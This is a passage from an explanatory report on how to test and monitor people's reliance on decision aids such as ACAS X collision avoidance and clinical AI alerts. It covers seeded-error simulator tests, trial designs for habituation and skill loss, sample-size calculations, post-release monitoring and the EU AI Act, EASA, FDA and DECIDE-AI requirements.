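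Estimates of R vary widely. Stroeve cites a study of 80,955 American encounters in which pilots responded to 62 percent of "climb" and "descend" advisories, and a survey of 3,800 pilots that suggests they don't follow about 11 percent of all advisories. The 2022 edition of EUROCONTROL's radar study found that, at 8 seconds, crews had ignored or contradicted 10 percent of first advisories and responded too weakly to another 31 percent. The 2020 edition's result was much worse, with 34 percent of responses in the wrong direction, but the 2022 edition used a newer method to classify responses.

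If both crews independently ignored 38 percent of advisories, neither would respond in 14 percent of encounters. The true figure for dangerous encounters is probably lower, since pilots often ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft. Testers should therefore run the simulation with a range of response rates and report whether the same system performs better throughout. A hospital simulating a new alert likewise needs to know how many alerts nurses act on, how long they take, and whether they respond to a second alert when they did not respond to the first.

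Shortcuts in modelling the sensors can also favour one system. Validation studies have usually simulated each encounter with perfect altimeters and added the altimeter error to the final separation afterwards. Stroeve found that this understated the risk for turning aircraft by 5 percent for TCAS and 39 percent for ACAS Xa. A small error can change which advisory the pilot gets, and the effect then grows. In two runs of one encounter, the planned flight paths were the same and one crew ignored TCAS, but the sensor errors differed slightly. The aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart in height in the first run and 53 feet apart in the second.

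### Checking the simulation in flight

Developers of ACAS Xa also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft. These flights could not show that the system was safe enough, because there were too few of them and the aircraft had to stay safely apart at all times. If a system never fails in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence), or about 1 percent for 300 trials.

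The flights let the developers check whether the simulator's predictions matched what happened in the air. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers used the data to correct their simulation tools and learned what pilots thought of the alerts. Ordinary airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, in unscripted traffic. Those flights led to changes in the traffic advisories and in how the system tracks other aircraft.

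### Seeding errors in a simulator

A good aid rarely gives wrong advice, so testers have to insert it. They can do this safely in a simulator or with past cases with known outcomes, but not with patients waiting for treatment. A typical test gives each operator a series of cases with correct advice, then one in which the aid recommends the wrong action or misses a danger.

How people respond to the first fault the machine misses best predicts what will happen in service. Among the students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned, 80 percent overlooked the first such fault and 22 percent overlooked the second. If the test had included five of these faults and the rate had stayed at 22 percent after the first, the average would have been about 34 percent. That average would be a poor guide to a control room where operators may work for a year before the machine first misses a fault.

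Testers can still measure how the same person responds to two kinds of failure, such as one missed danger and one wrong recommendation, because Bahner and colleagues found that experience with missed dangers did not carry over to wrong recommendations. But testers should vary the order between participants in case one failure does affect how they respond to the other.

The wrong advice should also appear on different cases for different participants. If every participant gets it on the hardest case, the tester can't tell whether the advice or the case caused the mistakes. A group that judges the same cases without advice shows how many mistakes people would have made anyway. The test also needs cases in which the correct advice is surprising, such as a recommendation to operate on a patient with mild symptoms. Otherwise, a remedy that makes operators reject anything unexpected will look like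 a success.

Testing operators with one seeded error reveals little about whether they would catch others. An operator who notices a dose ten times too high may miss one that is twice what it should be. The tester should choose errors that the aid has made or could plausibly make, and report how obvious each one is to an operator working alone.

### Why paid online volunteers mislead

Many studies of AI explanations have recruited participants online, which is much easier than finding 80 radiologists. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that only 12 of the 41 papers in their table tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for.

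Their survey suggests that the choice of participants and tasks affects the results. Of the studies that found automation bias, five used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The workers judged matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two other studies used people with relevant knowledge but gave them tasks that weren't part of their work. The studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias, and four found none.

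Ziadeh and Knoche argue that online workers want to finish quickly, so they may accept the aid's advice to save effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments support this, since people over-relied on the aid less when a correct answer earned them more money. A remedy that works by making people pay attention may therefore work very well in online tests but do little for professionals who already pay attention. Online workers also lack specialist knowledge, so testing a remedy on them can't show how specialists use that knowledge.

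The survey is weaker evidence than it appears. It reports nine studies with automation bias but then describes ten. Most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder than judgements about the present and may themselves increase reliance. Experts can be misled too, as clinicians were by the biased AI in Jabbour and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

Online studies are still a cheap way to weed out confusing labels and unreadable displays. Before relying on a measured reduction in misuse, a designer should repeat the test with the intended operators on a task from their own work. It also matters how complex or clear-cut the test cases are, but few of the surveyed studies reported this. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely on an aid more when a case is ambiguous than when it is obviously mild or severe. A test of mostly obvious cases could therefore miss the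 misuse that occurs in ordinary work.

### Randomised trials of repeated use

A simulator session lasts a few hours, but operators may use an aid for years. Wang and Baiocchi recommend that trials measure the aid's overall effect and what happens when people lose it, as well as the two effects described earlier, on first-time users and from habituation. The invented results below are for four groups of clinicians who had different experience with the aid by week 10.

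| Use of the aid | Correct decisions in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time in week 10 | 78% |
| Every week up to and including week 10 | 74% |
| Every week until week 9, but not in week 10 | 66% |

The differences between these groups give the four effects:

- The **immediate effect**, on first-time users, is 78 − 70 = +8 points.
- The **habituation effect**, from earlier use, is 74 − 78 = −4 points.
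- The **global effect** compares constant use with no use: 74 − 70 = +4 points. It equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The **skilling effect** shows how well people work after losing the aid, compared with people who never had it: 66 − 70 = −4 points.

A trial that only compared constant use with no use would show the 4-point gain but not that the benefit was shrinking or that clinicians had become worse at working alone. Because the trial assigns clinicians at random, changes in patients or workload are unlikely to explain a skilling effect, although they might in the colonoscopy study. A loss of attention could still explain it.

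If an aid does harm at first and good later, clinicians should practise with it before they use it on patients. If its benefit fades, they may be relying on it too much or ignoring it, and the tester has to find out which. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews for this. The reliance table would also distinguish the two if the trial recorded whether the advice was right.

### How learning and carry-over distort a trial

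Hospitals often randomise patients, so that the same doctor sees the aid's advice for some patients and not for others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give the wrong answer when earlier use changes behaviour. (Randomising individual decisions was the design of 52 of the 274 trials in their review, whose counts are approximate because they used an AI tool to screen the papers.)

Suppose an aid is right 80 percent of the time, and constant use makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In a yes-or-no decision, each extra point of agreement changes 0.8 points of decisions from wrong to right and 0.2 points from right to wrong, a net gain of 0.6 points. Constant use would therefore raise accuracy by 12 points. But if doctors in the trial see the advice for only half of their patients, and so develop only half of this habit, the trial would measure a gain of 6 points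 and underestimate the benefit of using the aid for everyone.

In this example, growing over-reliance raises the score because the aid is usually right. Over-reliance could still do harm overall if the aid gave its wrong advice in the most dangerous cases.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect on the trial. Doctors who get alerts for half of their patients see half as many false alarms as they would in normal use, so they tire of them less. The alert then looks better in the trial than it will be in service.

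Carry-over can also change the comparison cases. If doctors learn from the aid and apply the lesson to patients for whom they see no advice, the gap between aided and unaided cases shrinks, and the aid looks less useful than it is. If they lose skill, their decisions in unaided cases get worse, and the aid looks more useful than it is. Trials in which each doctor works first with the aid and then without it have the same problem.

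Randomising doctors instead of patients avoids this, as long as each doctor either always has the aid or never has it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design called a stepped double wedge to estimate all four effects. Some doctors always have the aid, some never do, and others either start or stop using it at different times. The software also runs silently on the unaided cases and records what it would have advised.

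This design needs many people, because only some of them contribute to each comparison. In one set of simulations, it needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising patients did if constant use raised agreement with the aid by 20 points, and about 3,700 if it raised agreement by only 5 points. The typical trial in the review had 89 decision-makers who made 28 decisions each. A hospital with 40 doctors would do better to randomise them to constant use or no use, although it then couldn't measure the other effects well.

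The method assumes that the aid stays the same during the trial and that doctors don't influence one another. Doctors in the same department talk about the software, so researchers may need to randomise whole departments. Language models are a harder problem because they can adapt to a user while the user adapts to them.

### How many people a test needs

To compare two groups in which each person meets one case of wrong advice, a tester can use this formula:

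people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who accept the wrong advice with the old and new designs. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If wrong acceptance falls from 60 to 30 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.09, or about 40 people. The same formula works for other errors.

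| Change to detect | People per group, one case each |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, from 60% to 30% | about 40 |
| Wrong advice accepted, from 5% to 2.5% | about 900 |
| Right advice rejected, from 5% to 10% | about 430 |

The remedy halves misuse in both of the first two rows, but the second row needs more than 20 times as many people because misuse is much rarer. A small study can therefore detect a remedy's effect on a common mistake, but it can't show much about an error that only one operator in 20 makes.

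The third row shows the side effect from the earlier example, in which a remedy halved misuse but doubled disuse. A study with 40 people per group would probably detect the benefit and miss the harm if each person saw only one case of right advice. Testers can give each person more of these cases, since they don't reveal that the aid makes mistakes. But ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people, because some people are generally more sceptical than others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, a study with ten cases per person needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many answers, or about 820 per group. That takes 82 people per group, which is still twice as many as the study needs to detect the benefit.

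### Monitoring in service

Even a large trial is small compared with everyday use, so some problems appear only after release. In aviation, accidents are too rare to reveal these problems in time. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for large jets at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. With about 75 million flight hours a year, that is one every eight or nine years. An update that doubled the risk could stay in use for years before the difference showed in the accident record.

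Monitors therefore count events that are more common than accidents. TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast a report whenever they issue a resolution advisory. An American programme combines these reports with radar tracks of nearby aircraft, so analysts can see what caused the advisory and what happened next. The fault may be in the airspace or the training rather than the software. The developers of ACAS X used monitoring findings about TCAS and the airspace to reduce unwanted alerts.

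Radar can't show why a pilot ignored an advisory, so monitors also need to ask the pilot. In the survey that Stroeve cites, the most common reason, at 45 percent of answers, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. In another 15 percent, the advisory had ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11 percent the aircraft was close to the ground. Only the first reason suggests pilots need more training in putting the advisory before their own judgement.

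A hospital can record the aid's advice, the version that gave it, the doctor's decision and, later, the true diagnosis. It should do this for cases without an alert too, or at least for a random sample of them. Even then, evidence builds up slowly. If an aid gives 1,000 recommendations a month and 2 percent are wrong, doctors meet 20 pieces of wrong advice a month. The hospital would need about two months before a change and two months after it to detect a fall in wrong acceptance from 60 to 30 percent. To detect a fall from 5 to 2.5 percent, it would need almost four years on each side. (Repeated cases from the same doctors would make both periods longer.)

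An aid that changes every month will never produce four years of comparable data, so at least some of the testing has to be repeated with each update. Comparing the old and new versions on the same cases shows which mistakes are new, but not whether doctors will catch them. To find that out, the hospital can put some of the new mistakes into a short simulator test before the update is released.

Releasing the update to a few randomly chosen departments first gives a better comparison than looking at the whole hospital before and after. In a before-and-after comparison, a winter rise in pneumonia or the arrival of new staff could look like an effect of the update. The hospital also has to decide in advance which results would make it return to the old version, such as a doubling of missed alerts, because people are tempted to explain away bad results once everyone has switched.

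### What authorities ask for

As of October 2026, the main rules and guidelines differ in whether they ask for evidence from real users.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, not yet in force for high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the AI |
| EASA's guidance on machine learning | Guidance | Mainly evidence about the software and its design |
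| FDA's human factors guidance | Guidance that the agency uses when it reviews medical devices | A test with representative users |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting guideline | A full account of an early clinical study, including its users |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch, so on a narrow reading, a system could comply even if nobody uses its override button in time. The article also doesn't require testing with users, although a company would probably struggle to show that oversight is effective without it.

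The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date covers uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and the August 2028 date covers AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft equipment to aviation law.

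The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first published guidance on machine learning in 2021 and finalised a second edition in 2024. According to Stroeve, the 2023 draft of the second edition said developers should show that a system performs its intended function, including in conditions beyond its training data. The draft covered systems that learn from labelled examples, but not yet those that learn by maximising a score, which are closer to ACAS X. Stroeve argues that the same aims should apply to collision avoidance, and that a robust system has to cope with pilots who respond in different ways. Developers could meet that aim with simulated pilots instead of real ones. The nine months of flights with airline pilots were part of the normal process for bringing a collision avoidance system into service.

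The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks most directly for evidence from users. For medical devices where a user's mistake could cause serious harm, its 2016 guidance recommends that manufacturers test the finished design under realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each group of intended users, such as nurses or patients. Manufacturers have to find the cause of every serious mistake.

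Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. A mistake that 10 percent of users make has a 79 percent chance of appearing at least once in a group that size, but one that 5 percent make has only a 54 percent chance. The group is too small to show that a remedy has halved misuse. The guidance is also older than most medical AI and doesn't specifically call for tests in which the device gives wrong advice, so a manufacturer could test whether nurses can read and acknowledge an alert but not whether they notice when it is wrong.

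An international group of researchers published DECIDE-AI in 2022 as a reporting guideline for small early studies of AI decision support with real clinicians and patients. Researchers who follow it report who the users were, how they were trained, how often they followed the advice, what errors occurred and how performance changed as users gained experience. It doesn't require anyone to run such a study or achieve a particular result. But a hospital considering an aid can use the guideline's checklist to request this information from the supplier, and a supplier that has tested only the software will have little of it to provide.
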